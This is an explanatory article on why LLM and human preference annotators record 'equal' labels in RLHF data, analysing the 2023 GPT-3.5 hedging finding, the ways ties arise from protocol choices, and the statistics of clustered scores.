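# Hedging by language-model annotators: how often AI and human preference labels say "equal", and why

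## How preference labels are collected, and three ways a comparison becomes "equal"

A preference label records which of two answers to the same question an annotator judged better. Developers of chat assistants collect many of these labels for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that did much to turn text predictors into assistants such as ChatGPT. Annotators pick a winner in most comparisons, but they label some "equal", and those comparisons are called ties.

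An LLM annotator, or LLM judge, is a language model that scores or compares answers in a person's place. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) found that labels from one such annotator, the early ChatGPT model GPT-3.5-Turbo, came out "equal" much more often than people's did. They called this hedging, by which they meant only a high share of "equal" labels, not caution. GPT-3.5 is now outdated, and it is still an open question whether language models in general record more ties than people, and how those ties get into the data. The effects of the ties also matter, because developers train and test other models on these labels.

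### From preferences to a reward model

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says the basic reason for collecting preferences is that nobody has written down a formula for how good a chat answer is. Lambert adds a practical reason, which is that it is far easier for both people and models to tell a better answer from a worse one than to write a good answer. Even if both answers are wrong, the label can still be useful by identifying the one that is less wrong.

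The labels train a reward model, which is a language model modified so that it returns a single number for a prompt and an answer. Write $r(x, y)$ for the number it gives to answer $y$ on prompt $x$. The usual recipe borrows the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, and sets the probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ to

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

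Only the gap between the two numbers counts. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 2 gives about 0.88. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

averaged over all pairs, where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. After that the reward model can stand in for the annotators. Developers use it to pick the best of many sampled answers, or as the reward when they train the assistant by reinforcement learning.

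An "equal" label has no place in that formula, because it comes with no chosen answer and no rejected one. Bansal and colleagues therefore threw out every "equal" pair before they trained a reward model on their pairwise labels. (Training objectives that accept ties do exist.)

Language models became preference annotators largely because they are cheap. Lambert puts the cost of a human preference label in 2026 at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and that of a language-model label at under a cent. Simple crowd work can cost less than a dollar per label. For *AlpacaFarm*, a simulator for research on learning from feedback, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid people 25 cents a pair, while their simulated annotators cost about $6 per thousand pairs.

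In two studies, low-cost AI labels performed about as well as human labels. In AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 with a single prompt agreed with human annotators 65% of the time, while humans agreed with each other 66% of the time. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) trained systems on each kind of label. Human evaluators preferred summaries from the system trained on AI labels to a common baseline 71% of the time, and those from the system trained on human labels 73% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both studies used models that are now well out of date (GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2), and today's judges are stronger.

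Human labels are still used, though, and Lambert's rule of thumb is that they are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels have little noise and a lot of bias. A model's tendency to choose ties therefore matters because it affects the whole dataset if that model does all the labelling, whereas the quirks of a few dozen human annotators probably cancel to some extent.

### Rankings and ratings

Suppose somebody asks an assistant what causes the tides, and it produces these two answers:

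- **A:** "The Moon's gravity, which pulls on the oceans."
- **B:** "The gravity of the Moon and, to a lesser degree, the Sun, which pulls on the oceans."

B is more complete. A is shorter and would satisfy most people.

In the pairwise ranking protocol, the annotator sees answers A and B together and says which is better. If the annotator picks B, the dataset gains one row containing the question, both answers, and the label "B".

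Under the pointwise rating protocol, the annotator reads the question with one answer at a time and scores that answer on a fixed scale. It may score answer B much later than answer A, with other material in between. Bansal and colleagues used whole numbers from 1 to 7 and asked annotators to weigh accuracy, coherence and harmlessness along with their own judgement. If A gets 5 and B gets 6, a script compares the scores and records "B". The finished row is the same as before, although no annotator expressed a preference between the two answers.

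A score shows how good an answer is, which a choice between two answers does not, so developers can use scores to see where a model is weak. But it is hard to define what a 5 means for a poem about roses in the style of Shakespeare, for example, and much easier to say which of two such poems one likes better. According to Lambert, common practice is to train on rankings, with ratings as a supplement.

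Many ranking interfaces use a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle. Despite the numbered scale, this is the ranking protocol rather than a rating, because the annotator sees both answers and gives one verdict on the pair.

### Three routes to "equal"

The most obvious way a comparison becomes "equal" is a **chosen tie**, where the annotator sees both tide answers and selects "equal". On the public voting site described in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), visitors compare two anonymous models' answers and either vote for one or click "tie" or "both are bad". The site offers the last two buttons to voters who are unsure, so even a deliberate tie can mean that the voter found the answers equally good or that the voter could not decide.

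A **score tie** occurs when an annotator rates two answers separately and gives them the same score. If both get a 6, the script labels the pair "equal", though the annotator never decided that they were and may well have preferred one if asked. With only seven whole numbers to choose from, answers that differ slightly in quality often get the same score. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical survey of the method, lists as a weakness of ratings that separate feedback on each output makes outputs of similar quality hard to tell apart.

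An **order tie** occurs when a model picks a different answer after the two answers swap places in the prompt. LLM judges are known to have a position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, so collectors often ask twice, swapping the answers the second time. For the tides question, the prompt first shows A as "Output (a)" and B as "Output (b)", and the model replies "Output (a)", which means A. After the swap, B is "Output (a)", and the model again replies "Output (a)", which now means B. The script records "equal" because A and B have one verdict each.

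The model picked a different answer in each order and never called the two equal. This may mean that the answers are close in quality, since a large difference would presumably have outweighed the effect of position. But a judge with a strong enough position bias will produce order ties even when one answer is much better.

| Route | What the annotator produced | What the dataset contains |
|---|---|---|
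| Chosen tie | One selection of "equal" | Tides question, A, B, "equal" |
| Score tie | A score of 6 for A and a score of 6 for B | Tides question, A, B, "equal" |
| Order tie | "Output (a)" with A first, "Output (a)" with B first | Tides question, A, B, "equal" |

The right-hand column is the same in every row, so the finished labels, and any tie rate calculated from them, don't show how each comparison became "equal". Finding out requires the raw scores or the pair of verdicts, if the collectors kept them, or else a careful reading of the prompt.

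The ranking half of the study by Bansal and colleagues puts chosen ties and order ties under a single label. Human annotators could select "equal", so their ties are chosen ties. The prompt allowed GPT-3.5-Turbo to print only "Output (a)" or "Output (b)", and the researchers recorded an order tie when its verdict flipped after they swapped the order of the outputs.

### Collectors decide how many ties they get

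Each route to a tie depends on a rule that the collectors wrote, so collectors can change the number of ties without changing the annotators or the answers. Quite a few have eliminated ties altogether.

Dubois and colleagues gave their human annotators in AlpacaFarm four options, with no tie: response 1 is better, response 1 is slightly better, response 2 is slightly better, or response 2 is better. An annotator who found the two tide answers equally good would have had to call one of them slightly better. The guidelines include an example where both answers fail the instruction in nearly the same way and either "slightly better" option is acceptable, but annotators were asked to use these options as little as possible. About 18% of the labels were still "slightly better". Some of the pairs differed only in punctuation, so some of these labels would probably have been ties if that option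 had existed, but there is no way to know how many. For training, the researchers counted "slightly better" as an ordinary win. The resulting tie rate of zero doesn't show how often people found the answers equal.

A scale with an even number of points has the same effect, because it has no midpoint. Some early RLHF work used an eight-point scale and reduced each rating to a win or loss before training the reward model.

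The language models in AlpacaFarm followed the instruction to choose less reliably than the people did. ChatGPT, which powered four of the thirteen simulated annotators, often returned something like "Neither is better, this depends on personal preferences" although the prompt told it to choose. The researchers lowered the probability of tokens (the words or word-pieces that a model produces at each step) such as "Neither" and "Both", and raised the probability of the tokens they wanted. Another fix was to ask for a true-or-false field stating whether the first output was preferred. These fixes removed the option of a tie, which the model had in effect been choosing. AlpacaFarm also dealt with position bias differently, by putting the two answers in random order and asking once. Order ties cannot occur either, because each annotator gives no second verdict that could contradict the first,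 but the bias remains in the data as extra noise.

Other pipelines don't ask for a written verdict. Lee and colleagues prompted PaLM 2 with two candidate answers, numbered 1 and 2, and measured the model's probabilities of producing "1" or "2" as the next token. They rescaled the two to sum to one. If the model gives "1" a probability of 0.42 and "2" a probability of 0.28, the label becomes [0.6, 0.4]. The rescaling discards any probability the model gave to other continuations, including "Neither".

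Lee and colleagues also asked in both orders, but they averaged the results. If the judge gives answer A a probability of 0.70 when A comes first and 0.35 when B comes first, a collector who looks only at the winners sees A and then B, and writes "equal". The average is 0.525, so Lee and colleagues would have written [0.525, 0.475], a very slight preference for A. An exact [0.5, 0.5] is possible in principle, but the format has no "equal" label, so the pair stays in the training set and the reward model learns from it. With a label of [0.6, 0.4], the training loss is smallest when $\sigma(r_1 - r_2) = 0.6$, a gap of about 0.4 between the two rewards. This target gap shrinks towards zero as the label approaches an even split.

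The same trick removes most score ties. In a variant of their method, Lee and colleagues asked the model to rate a single answer from 1 to 10, then averaged all ten scores weighted by their probabilities, $\sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i)$, instead of taking the most likely score. Suppose 6 is the most likely score for both tide answers, with probability 0.6. The remaining probability for A is 0.3 on 5 and 0.1 on 7, and for B it is 0.1 on 5 and 0.3 on 7. Taking the most likely score gives a tie at 6. The weighted averages are 5.8 for A and 6.2 for B, though a difference that small may not mean anything.

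In their human evaluations, evaluators had to rank the summaries and the helpful-dialogue answers without ties. This did not work for harmlessness, because many answers were equally safe and hard to rank, so the researchers had evaluators judge each answer separately as harmless or harmful.

Ties can also disappear after scoring. UltraFeedback, the first prominent preference dataset made with AI feedback, contains several scored answers to each prompt. The procedure Lambert describes pairs the highest-scoring answer with a randomly selected lower-scoring one, so the resulting pairs contain no ties, even if the judge often gave answers the same score.

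With earlier models, collectors read the probabilities of two tokens. Lambert writes that the judge now more commonly explains its reasoning and then selects an answer. This written verdict makes ties possible again, depending on whether the prompt offers a tie and how collectors handle verdicts that change with the order of the responses.

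## The 2023 study that compared GPT-3.5 with human annotators

Bansal and colleagues, who presented their study at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024, mainly wanted to know whether ratings and rankings lead to the same preferences. They collected ratings and rankings of the same answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo and from people. The finding about hedging takes up one paragraph of their paper and comes from two small tables that cross-tabulate the ratings and rankings.

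### Answers, annotators and instructions

The answers came from Alpaca-7B, a small model that Stanford researchers made in early 2023 by training Meta's LLaMA to follow instructions. Bansal and colleagues gave it about 5,200 instructions: 4,000 from Dolly, a collection of human-written prompts; 252 expert-written requests from Self-Instruct; and 1,000 from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of language tasks, leaving out tasks that need only a yes or no. Alpaca wrote five answers to each instruction, which makes ten possible pairs. Because one small model wrote all five, many of the pairs were probably close in quality, and any annotator might have judged quite a few of them equal.

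GPT-3.5-Turbo rated about 24,600 answers one at a time and compared about 46,500 pairs, each in both orders. The researchers set the temperature to 0 so that the model would give its most probable output instead of a random draw.

They then picked 500 of the pairs at random for people to label. Thirteen workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, gave ratings, and another 13 gave rankings. Four workers labelled each item, which produced 4,000 ratings and 2,000 rankings. To compare the two protocols, the researchers picked three of the four workers at random and combined their labels into one.

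GPT-3.5 and the workers had the same guidelines on what makes an answer good, but not the same options. In the rating prompt, a 1 meant a terrible, useless and possibly damaging answer, and a 7 meant an answer the annotator could not think of a way to improve. The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 to think step by step before giving a number. The ranking prompt offered no tie, and in it they asked for the "preferred (least wrong)" output and no other text, so GPT-3.5 could not reason in writing before choosing.

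Workers on the ranking task saw a button for each of the two responses and a third that read "Equally Good/Bad (Use Sparingly)". The paper's formal definition of the ranking protocol includes "equal" among the annotator's options, but in practice only the human annotators had that option.

### The two cross-tables

Each pair in the tables below has two labels, one from the ranking (rows) and one that the researchers worked out from the ratings (columns). The first table covers about 42,000 comparisons by GPT-3.5-Turbo.

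| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Ratings: equal | Ratings: response 1 | Ratings: response 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking: equal | 27.7% | 9.7% | 9.7% | 47.1% |
| Ranking: response 1 | 14.7% | 7.4% | 4.4% | 26.5% |
| Ranking: response 2 | 15.0% | 4.5% | 6.9% | 26.4% |
| Total | 57.4% | 21.6% | 21.0% | |

The second covers the 500 comparisons by people. (Some of its totals are off by 0.1 because of rounding.)

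| People | Ratings: equal | Ratings: response 1 | Ratings: response 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking: equal | 13.3% | 8.2% | 9.3% | 30.9% |
| Ranking: response 1 | 12.4% | 13.1% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| Ranking: response 2 | 15.1% | 7.8% | 14.2% | 37.1% |
| Total | 40.8% | 29.1% | 30.0% | |

GPT-3.5's ratings were "equal" for 57.4% of pairs, compared with 40.8% for people's ratings. In the rankings, GPT-3.5 labeled 47.1% of pairs "equal" and people labeled 30.9% "equal". The model's share was about 16 percentage points higher in both protocols, which Bansal and colleagues called hedging.

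The gap is too large to be explained by which 500 pairs were picked, since the 95% margin of error on the human ranking figure is about 4 points either way (arithmetic). The choice of workers is a bigger worry, because only 13 people produced all the human rankings, and a few who often chose "equal" could have moved the rate noticeably. When the researchers redrew the three workers four times, the disagreement between ratings and rankings had a standard deviation of only 1.6%, but each redraw used the same small pool of people.

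Ratings produced more ties than rankings, which the authors attribute to GPT-3.5 giving a large share of the answers a 5 or a 6. Two answers in that range can only tie or differ by one point. GPT-3.5 gave a perfect 7 to fewer than 5% of the answers, while people gave it to a large proportion.

GPT-3.5 rated most of Alpaca's answers as good but short of perfect, giving them a 5 or 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 rather than the midpoint of 4. People were also generous, and about 80% of the scores from both were above 4. GPT-3.5's many 5s and 6s can explain many of its score ties, but they don't directly explain the 47.1% of ties in the rankings, where GPT-3.5 gave no scores. They also can't explain why people, too, tied more often in ratings than in rankings.

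### Contradictions on one side, a discouraged button on the other

GPT-3.5's ranking ties are all order ties, so 47.1% is the share of pairs on which it contradicted itself. A judge that picked at random would do so on half of all pairs. The 30.9% for people instead measures how often workers deliberately chose a tie, using a button they had been asked to use sparingly.

Using the same procedure for people and GPT-3.5 might well narrow the gap. People would probably have chosen more ties without the words "Use Sparingly". If they had judged each pair twice, in both orders, they would sometimes have contradicted themselves too, and the same rule would have counted those contradictions as ties. It is harder to guess how often GPT-3.5 would have chosen a tie, because the researchers never gave it that option.

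The ratings are a fairer comparison, since the model and the workers both gave whole-number scores to one answer at a time. But tied scores are not deliberate either, so GPT-3.5 never compared two answers and chose "equal" anywhere in the dataset. The model's recorded labels do differ from the workers', which matters to developers who train on them, but the study cannot show that the model hedged deliberately.

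The same mismatch appears in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024), a follow-up that Bansal also led. A newer version of GPT-3.5-Turbo answered every comparison twice to offset order effects, while people could choose "equal" if they had no decisive preference.

Being forced to choose can also make somewhat newer models inconsistent. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the small models GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini gave two sets of answers nearly the same scores, with mean gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 points on a 10-point scale. When asked to compare the answers directly, they still picked winners, but on many questions with almost no score gap, the winner kept changing. Recording every such change as "equal" would produce many ties that didn't reflect caution by the models.

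According to *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), a judge's tie is well calibrated when people also don't commit to one answer, but it is a loss of resolution when people agree that one answer is better. The 2023 cross-tables can't separate these cases because they compare ratings with rankings within each kind of annotator. Separating them would require comparing GPT-3.5's label with the workers' votes on the same pair.

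### Did combining three workers change the human figures?

Each human label combines three workers' judgments, while GPT-3.5's labels come from one model. Combining could have lowered the human tie rates and so created GPT-3.5's surplus of ties, but some arithmetic suggests that it didn't.

Take the rankings first, and suppose that three workers vote independently, each with the probabilities in the right-hand column of the human table: 0.309 for "equal", 0.320 for response 1 and 0.371 for response 2. The probability that at least two of them choose "equal" is

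$$3(0.309)^2(0.691) + (0.309)^3 \approx 0.227.$$

In another 22.0% of cases, all three workers choose differently, so there is no majority. If the collector drops those cases, the tie rate is 0.227 / 0.780, or 29.2%, close to each worker's individual rate of 30.9%.

If the collector records a three-way split as "equal", the tie rate rises to about 45%. A recorded rate of 30.9% would then mean that each worker had chosen "equal" only about 21% of the time, and the gap between GPT-3.5 and a single person would be wider than the gap in the tables. These figures assume that workers vote independently. Real workers don't, because they look at the same two answers, and the more they agree, the less any voting rule matters.

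Combining three people's ratings can raise the tie rate considerably. Suppose each worker gives every answer a 4, 5, 6 or 7 with equal probability. One worker will then give two answers the same score 25% of the time. If the collector averages three workers' scores and rounds to a whole number, high and low scores mostly cancel, so 5 and 6 each come up 44% of the time and two answers tie 39% of the time.

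Rounding causes the increase, since unrounded averages would tie only 14% of the time. In the examples that Bansal and colleagues print, scores of 4, 4 and 5 become a 4, and scores of 7, 6 and 7 become a 7. This is consistent with rounding the average, but also with taking the median, which would produce ties 29% of the time.

These numbers are only illustrative, and the true effect is presumably smaller because real scores depend on the answer. But they suggest that combining workers' scores, if it had any effect, raised the human score-tie rate. A single person would then have tied on fewer than 40.8% of pairs, and the model would have tied more often than one person by over 16 points.

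### Did the same pairs tie twice?

If an "equal" label meant that two answers were about equally good, a pair that tied in the ratings should also tend to tie in the rankings. The cross-tables provide a test. If the two kinds of tie were unrelated, the probability that a pair tied in both would be the product of the separate probabilities, which is 0.574 × 0.471, or 27.0%, for GPT-3.5 and 0.408 × 0.309, or 12.6%, for people (calculated, like everything in the third column below).

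| | Tie in ratings | Tie in rankings | Tie in both, if unrelated | Tie in both, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 57.4% | 47.1% | 27.0% | 27.7% |
| People | 40.8% | 30.9% | 12.6% | 13.3% |

The observed figures are less than one point above what unrelated ties would give, so a tie in one protocol barely predicts a tie in the other. GPT-3.5 ranked two answers as tied 48% of the time when it had given them the same score and 46% of the time when it had given them different scores. For people, the two figures are 33% and 30%, a difference well within the noise for 500 pairs.

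Identical answers may explain even GPT-3.5's small excess. Alpaca must sometimes have given the same answer twice, especially to short factual questions. Two identical answers should receive identical scores, and swapping them leaves the prompt unchanged, so the model repeats "Output (a)" or "Output (b)" and the script records an order tie. If about 3% of the pairs were identical and ties were unrelated in the rest, that would account for the whole excess.

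This test doesn't rule out a general tendency to answer "equal", because a model that was equally likely to call any pair a tie, whatever the answers, would also produce unrelated ties. The results are still evidence against treating the "equal" labels as a list of the pairs whose answers were equally good.

Labels with a winner better predicted the label from the other protocol. When GPT-3.5 picked a winner in both its ratings and its ranking, it picked the same one 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Human annotators did so 66% of the time.

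Bansal and colleagues think that ratings and rankings disagree mostly on pairs that are close in quality, and they have some evidence for this. When people's ratings and rankings picked the same winner, the two scores differed by 1.58 points on average, compared with 1.28 when they picked different winners. GPT-3.5's averages were 1.22 and 1.12. Two different whole numbers are at least 1 apart, so an average of 1.12 means that nearly all of those gaps were a single point. A winner in GPT-3.5's ratings was usually a 6 against a 5, and a one-point shift in one score might have made the pair a tie. It is therefore not very surprising that score ties predict so little about the ranking.

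The many ties also make GPT-3.5 look more consistent than it is in the paper's main result. Its ratings and rankings gave the same label on 42.0% of pairs, compared with 40.6% for people. (The paper's introduction swaps the corresponding disagreement figures, giving 58% for people and 59.4% for GPT-3.5.) An annotator that often answers "equal" will match itself more often by chance. Unrelated ratings and rankings with the same share of each label would have matched on 38.3% of GPT-3.5's pairs and 33.0% of people's. GPT-3.5 was therefore only 3.7 points above chance, while people were 7.6 points above it, even though different workers did the rating and the ranking.

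The researchers also ran smaller checks with other settings, but these are of limited help in understanding ties. GPT-4's ratings and rankings disagreed on 50% of pairs, with a margin of about 4 points. That figure combines ties in one protocol with outright reversals, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4 recorded fewer ties. In another check, annotators scored both answers from 1 to 7 while looking at them together. The preferences from these scores differed from those based on separate ratings in 58% of 500 comparisons, so seeing the other answer matters even when the scale stays the same.

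A later study found the same result more clearly with a much stronger model. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored answers separately from 0 to 100 and also compared 7,000 pairs directly, with "TIE" as an option. In 3,662 pairs, the scores tied although the study's reference standard preferred one answer. When GPT-5 saw the answers in these pairs together, it picked a winner 97.9% of the time, and its accuracy was 78.5%. The separate scores therefore missed preferences that GPT-5 could express, usually correctly, when it compared the answers directly.

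Ties can also be more common when the answers are closer in quality. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) tested recent models on pairs of passages with known grades of relevance to a search query. The models tied on roughly 24% to over 45% of the pairs, and more often when the two grades were closer. GPT-3.5 may also have tied slightly more often on close pairs in each protocol, but if so, the tendency was too weak to make the same pairs tie in both.

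### The same people in both formats

Since one group of workers rated answers and another ranked them, the human cross-table mixes the effect of the format with differences between people. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) avoided this by having the same people do both. It used 720 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Thirty-three people on a graduate computer-science course labelled 40 pairs each, with two annotators per pair. Each person rated single answers from 1 to 5 and, at a different time and with the items reshuffled, chose between the two answers or selected "None".

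They selected "None" for 20% of the pairs, compared with 30.9% ties in the 2023 human rankings. The studies used different answers, annotators and instructions, and the 20% counts individual labels rather than combined ones, so there is no single human tie rate to compare a model with. GPT-3.5's 47.1% would look more extreme compared with 20%, but nobody ran GPT-3.5 on those 720 pairs.

The same person often gave different labels in the two formats. On 60% of the pairs, a person's two ratings implied the same label as their direct choice. If a tie in either format counts as agreeing with any label, the figure rises to 88%. So 28% of the pairs were a tie in one format only, and on the remaining 12% the person reversed their preference. Two different people who both used the preference format gave the same label 59% of the time, so changing the format affected the labels about as much as changing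 the person.

Dsouza and Kovatchev describe the 20% as in line with the ratings. If ratings also tied on about 20% of pairs, then by calculation about 6% of pairs tied in both formats, compared with 4% if the ties were unrelated. Roughly three in ten of the pairs a person labelled "None" would then also have received tied scores from that person. That would be a stronger link than in the 2023 tables, perhaps because the same people did both tasks, but most ties would still have appeared in only one format.

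The pairs that people found hard also changed with the format. The researchers called a pair ambiguous if its two annotators were at least three points apart, and the ambiguous pairs in the two formats had an overlap of only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. They concluded that very few pairs are ambiguous for everybody, and that the difficulty depends more on how the researchers ask than on the pair.

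Their tests of language models are less useful for studying tie rates. In one test, they measured how improbable each answer was under eight small models, each with at most 8 billion parameters, and counted the more probable answer as the preferred one. They labelled the 20% of pairs with the smallest differences "no preference", which fixed the tie rate in advance. The overlap between the items that were ambiguous for the models and those that were ambiguous for people was less than 0.07.

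In a second test, the researchers prompted four of the models to choose among five labels, including "N" for neither. Three models' labels correlated with people's at only 0.2 to 0.25, and the smallest model's did not correlate at all. Unlike GPT-3.5 in 2023, these models had a tie option, but the researchers report only the correlations and not how often a model chose "N".

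## How clustered scores turn into ties

GPT-3.5 and the human annotators both produced ties more often in the 2023 ratings than in the rankings. A score tie occurs when a rater happens to give two responses the same score, without choosing to call them equal. How often this happens depends on how the rater spreads scores over the scale.

### The chance that two scores match

Let $p_k$ be the share of answers to which a rater gives the score $k$. Pick two answers at random and assume, for now, that the score of one carries no information about the score of the other. Both get a 5 with probability $p_5^2$, both get a 6 with probability $p_6^2$, and so on. A pair can tie at only one number, so these probabilities add up:

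$$P(\text{tie}) = \sum_k p_k^2.$$

The two raters below are invented. The first rater's scores cluster at 5 and 6, roughly as GPT-3.5's did in the study by Bansal and colleagues, and the second rater gives 7 most often, as people did.

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | P(tie) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered at 5 and 6 | 0% | 0% | 6% | 10% | 40% | 40% | 4% | 33.5% |
| Peaked at 7 | 2% | 3% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 45% | 27.9% |

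For the first rater, the sum is 0.06² + 0.10² + 0.40² + 0.40² + 0.04² = 0.335, of which pairs of 5s and pairs of 6s contribute 0.32. For the second rater, the sum is 0.279, of which pairs of 7s contribute 0.20.

The formula uses only the share of answers that get each score, so a cluster's position on the scale doesn't affect the tie rate. A harsh rater who gave 40% of answers a 1 and 40% a 2, and split the rest as the first rater does, would also tie on 33.5% of pairs. A rater who gave half the answers a 1 and half a 7 would tie on 50%. Some real judges do cluster at the top. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), scores from judges in the Qwen3 family clustered near 10 on a 10-point scale, which made candidate solutions harder to tell apart.

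On a seven-point scale, the tie rate is lowest when a rater uses every score equally often, at 1/7, or 14.3%. A rater with a central tendency, who never gives a 1 or a 7, has five scores left, so the lowest possible rate rises to 20%. (The judges in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also compressed the scale.) The extra ties come from using fewer scores, so a rater who never gave a 3 or a 4 would have the same 20% minimum.

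For the same reason, a longer scale reduces ties only if the rater uses the extra numbers. With 100 numbers, the lowest possible tie rate is 1%. When asked for scores from 1 to 100 in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 mostly stayed above 70 and gave 90 or 95 far more often than 92. GPT-5, a newer model, also used only about 20 different numbers on a 0–100 scale in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, and its scores tied on 66.5% of pairs. The small number of levels, which the paper gives as the cause, can't fully explain this rate, because 20 levels used equally often, with independent scores, would produce ties on only 5% of pairs. Either GPT-5 used a few levels for most of its scores, or it tended to give answers to the same prompt the same score.

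### Answers to one instruction get similar scores

GPT-3.5's actual score-tie rate in 2023 was 57.4%, well above the 33.5% of the invented rater that resembles it. The gap may exist because the invented distribution is too spread out. But if scores are independent, the tie rate can't exceed the share of the most common score, since $\sum p_k^2 \le p_{\max}\sum p_k = p_{\max}$. For spread alone to explain the gap, GPT-3.5 would have had to give the same score to at least 57.4% of all answers. Bansal and colleagues report only that 5 and 6 together made up the majority of scores, so this can't be ruled out.

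A likelier reason is that the scores aren't independent. The researchers compared two answers to the same instruction, both written by Alpaca-7B, rather than two picked at random from the whole dataset. If the instruction is to name the capital of France, all five answers are probably right and score high, while if it is to solve a puzzle that Alpaca can't solve, all five are probably bad.

To allow for this, let $p_k(x)$ be the share of answers to instruction $x$ that get the score $k$. The chance of a tie on that instruction is $\sum_k p_k(x)^2$, and the overall rate is the average over instructions. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, so

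$$P(\text{tie}) = \sum_k \bar p_k^{\,2} + \sum_k \mathrm{Var}_x\big(p_k(x)\big),$$

where $\bar p_k$ is the overall share of score $k$. The first sum is the old formula. The second is never negative, so differences between instructions can only add ties. (Within one instruction, the calculation still treats the scores as independent.)

Suppose that half the instructions are easy for Alpaca and half are hard, with these scores:

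| Score | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | P(tie) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy instructions | 0% | 0% | 12% | 80% | 8% | 66.1% |
| Hard instructions | 12% | 20% | 68% | 0% | 0% | 51.7% |
| All answers together | 6% | 10% | 40% | 40% | 4% | 58.9% |

The bottom row has the same score distribution as the first invented rater, but its tie rate is 58.9% instead of 33.5%. The variances account for the 25.4-point difference. A histogram of all the scores would look identical in both cases, so you can't predict how often a judge will tie from a histogram alone.

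The size of the gaps between scores gives some separate support for this explanation. If the scores in the bottom row were independent, the pairs that did not tie would differ by 1.43 points on average. With the easy and hard instructions kept apart, they differ by 1.22. In the 2023 data, GPT-3.5's average gap was 1.22 points when its ranking and ratings agreed on the winner, and 1.12 when they disagreed. The match at 1.22 is partly luck, since the distributions are invented, but gaps this small would be expected if scores moved together within an instruction.

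Newer judges show the same pattern. In the GPT-5 experiment, 74% of the variance in the judge's scores lay between prompts, compared with 59% in the easy-and-hard example. The GPT-5 experiment's candidate answers came from different Llama models and system prompts, so the similarity can't all be due to a single author repeating itself, and much of it must come from the prompt. A pilot in the same paper used a single author but only 24 prompts, and its judge, GPT-4.1-mini, tied on 69.4% of pairs.

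Repeated scores within a set also produce many ties. If four of the five answers to an instruction get a 6 and the fifth gets a 5, six of the ten pairs tie. GPT-3.5 produced ties at about this rate.

### From many probabilities to one score

So far a score has been a single number, but a language model computes a probability for every number on the scale. At temperature 0, as in the 2023 study, the program keeps only the most likely one. Suppose a judge has these probabilities for two answers:

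| | 4 | 5 | 6 | Most likely score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 5% | 55% | 40% | 5 | 5.35 |
| Answer B | 35% | 55% | 10% | 5 | 4.75 |

The most likely score is 5 for both, so the script records a tie. Lee and colleagues used the expected score, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities. This is 4 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.55 + 6 × 0.40 = 5.35 for A and 4.75 for B, so A wins by 0.6 points. *SAGEval* (2024) takes this average from G-Eval, an earlier scoring method, and uses it to deal with ties and skewed scores.

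Sampling scores according to their probabilities would also break many of these ties. A and B tie every time at temperature 0, but with sampling they would draw the same number 36% of the time (the sum of the products in each column, 0.05 × 0.35 + 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.36). A would score higher in 55% of the draws and B in 9%.

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that two answers can have the same most likely score but different expected scores. Suppose a judge gives each answer a score of $m$ with probability $1 - \varepsilon$ and another score $a$ with probability $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is less than one half and differs between the answers. Each expected score is $m + \varepsilon(a - m)$, so the expected scores differ too. Expected scores can still tie in other cases. For example, if a judge is certain that one answer deserves a 5, and gives another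 a 4, 5 or 6 with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, both expected scores are 5.

Taking the most likely score can also exaggerate a difference. If the judge assigns one answer a 51% probability of a 5 and a 49% probability of a 6, and the other answer the reverse, the recorded scores are a full point apart, while the expected scores are 5.49 and 5.51.

The discarded probabilities contain usable information. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that where GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on a nine-point scale, its expected scores had an accuracy of 72%. But the probabilities contain less usable information if the judge writes out its reasoning before scoring. On the same benchmark, a short explanation cut the typical spread of GPT-4o's probabilities from about 0.8 of a point to 0.3. Once a judge has written that an answer leaves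 out the Sun, the score is nearly settled, so the expected score is close to the most likely one. GPT-3.5 also reasoned before it rated in 2023, so expected scores might have broken fewer of its ties than the table above suggests.

When a judge reasons before scoring, much of the uncertainty is in which explanation it writes. A collector can capture this uncertainty by sampling the whole reply several times at a higher temperature and averaging the scores. This also works when a company hides its model's probabilities, which is why Stureborg and colleagues drew ten replies per item from OpenAI's models. The average of ten scores from 1 to 5 can take 41 values instead of five. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) used 20 runs for the same purpose.

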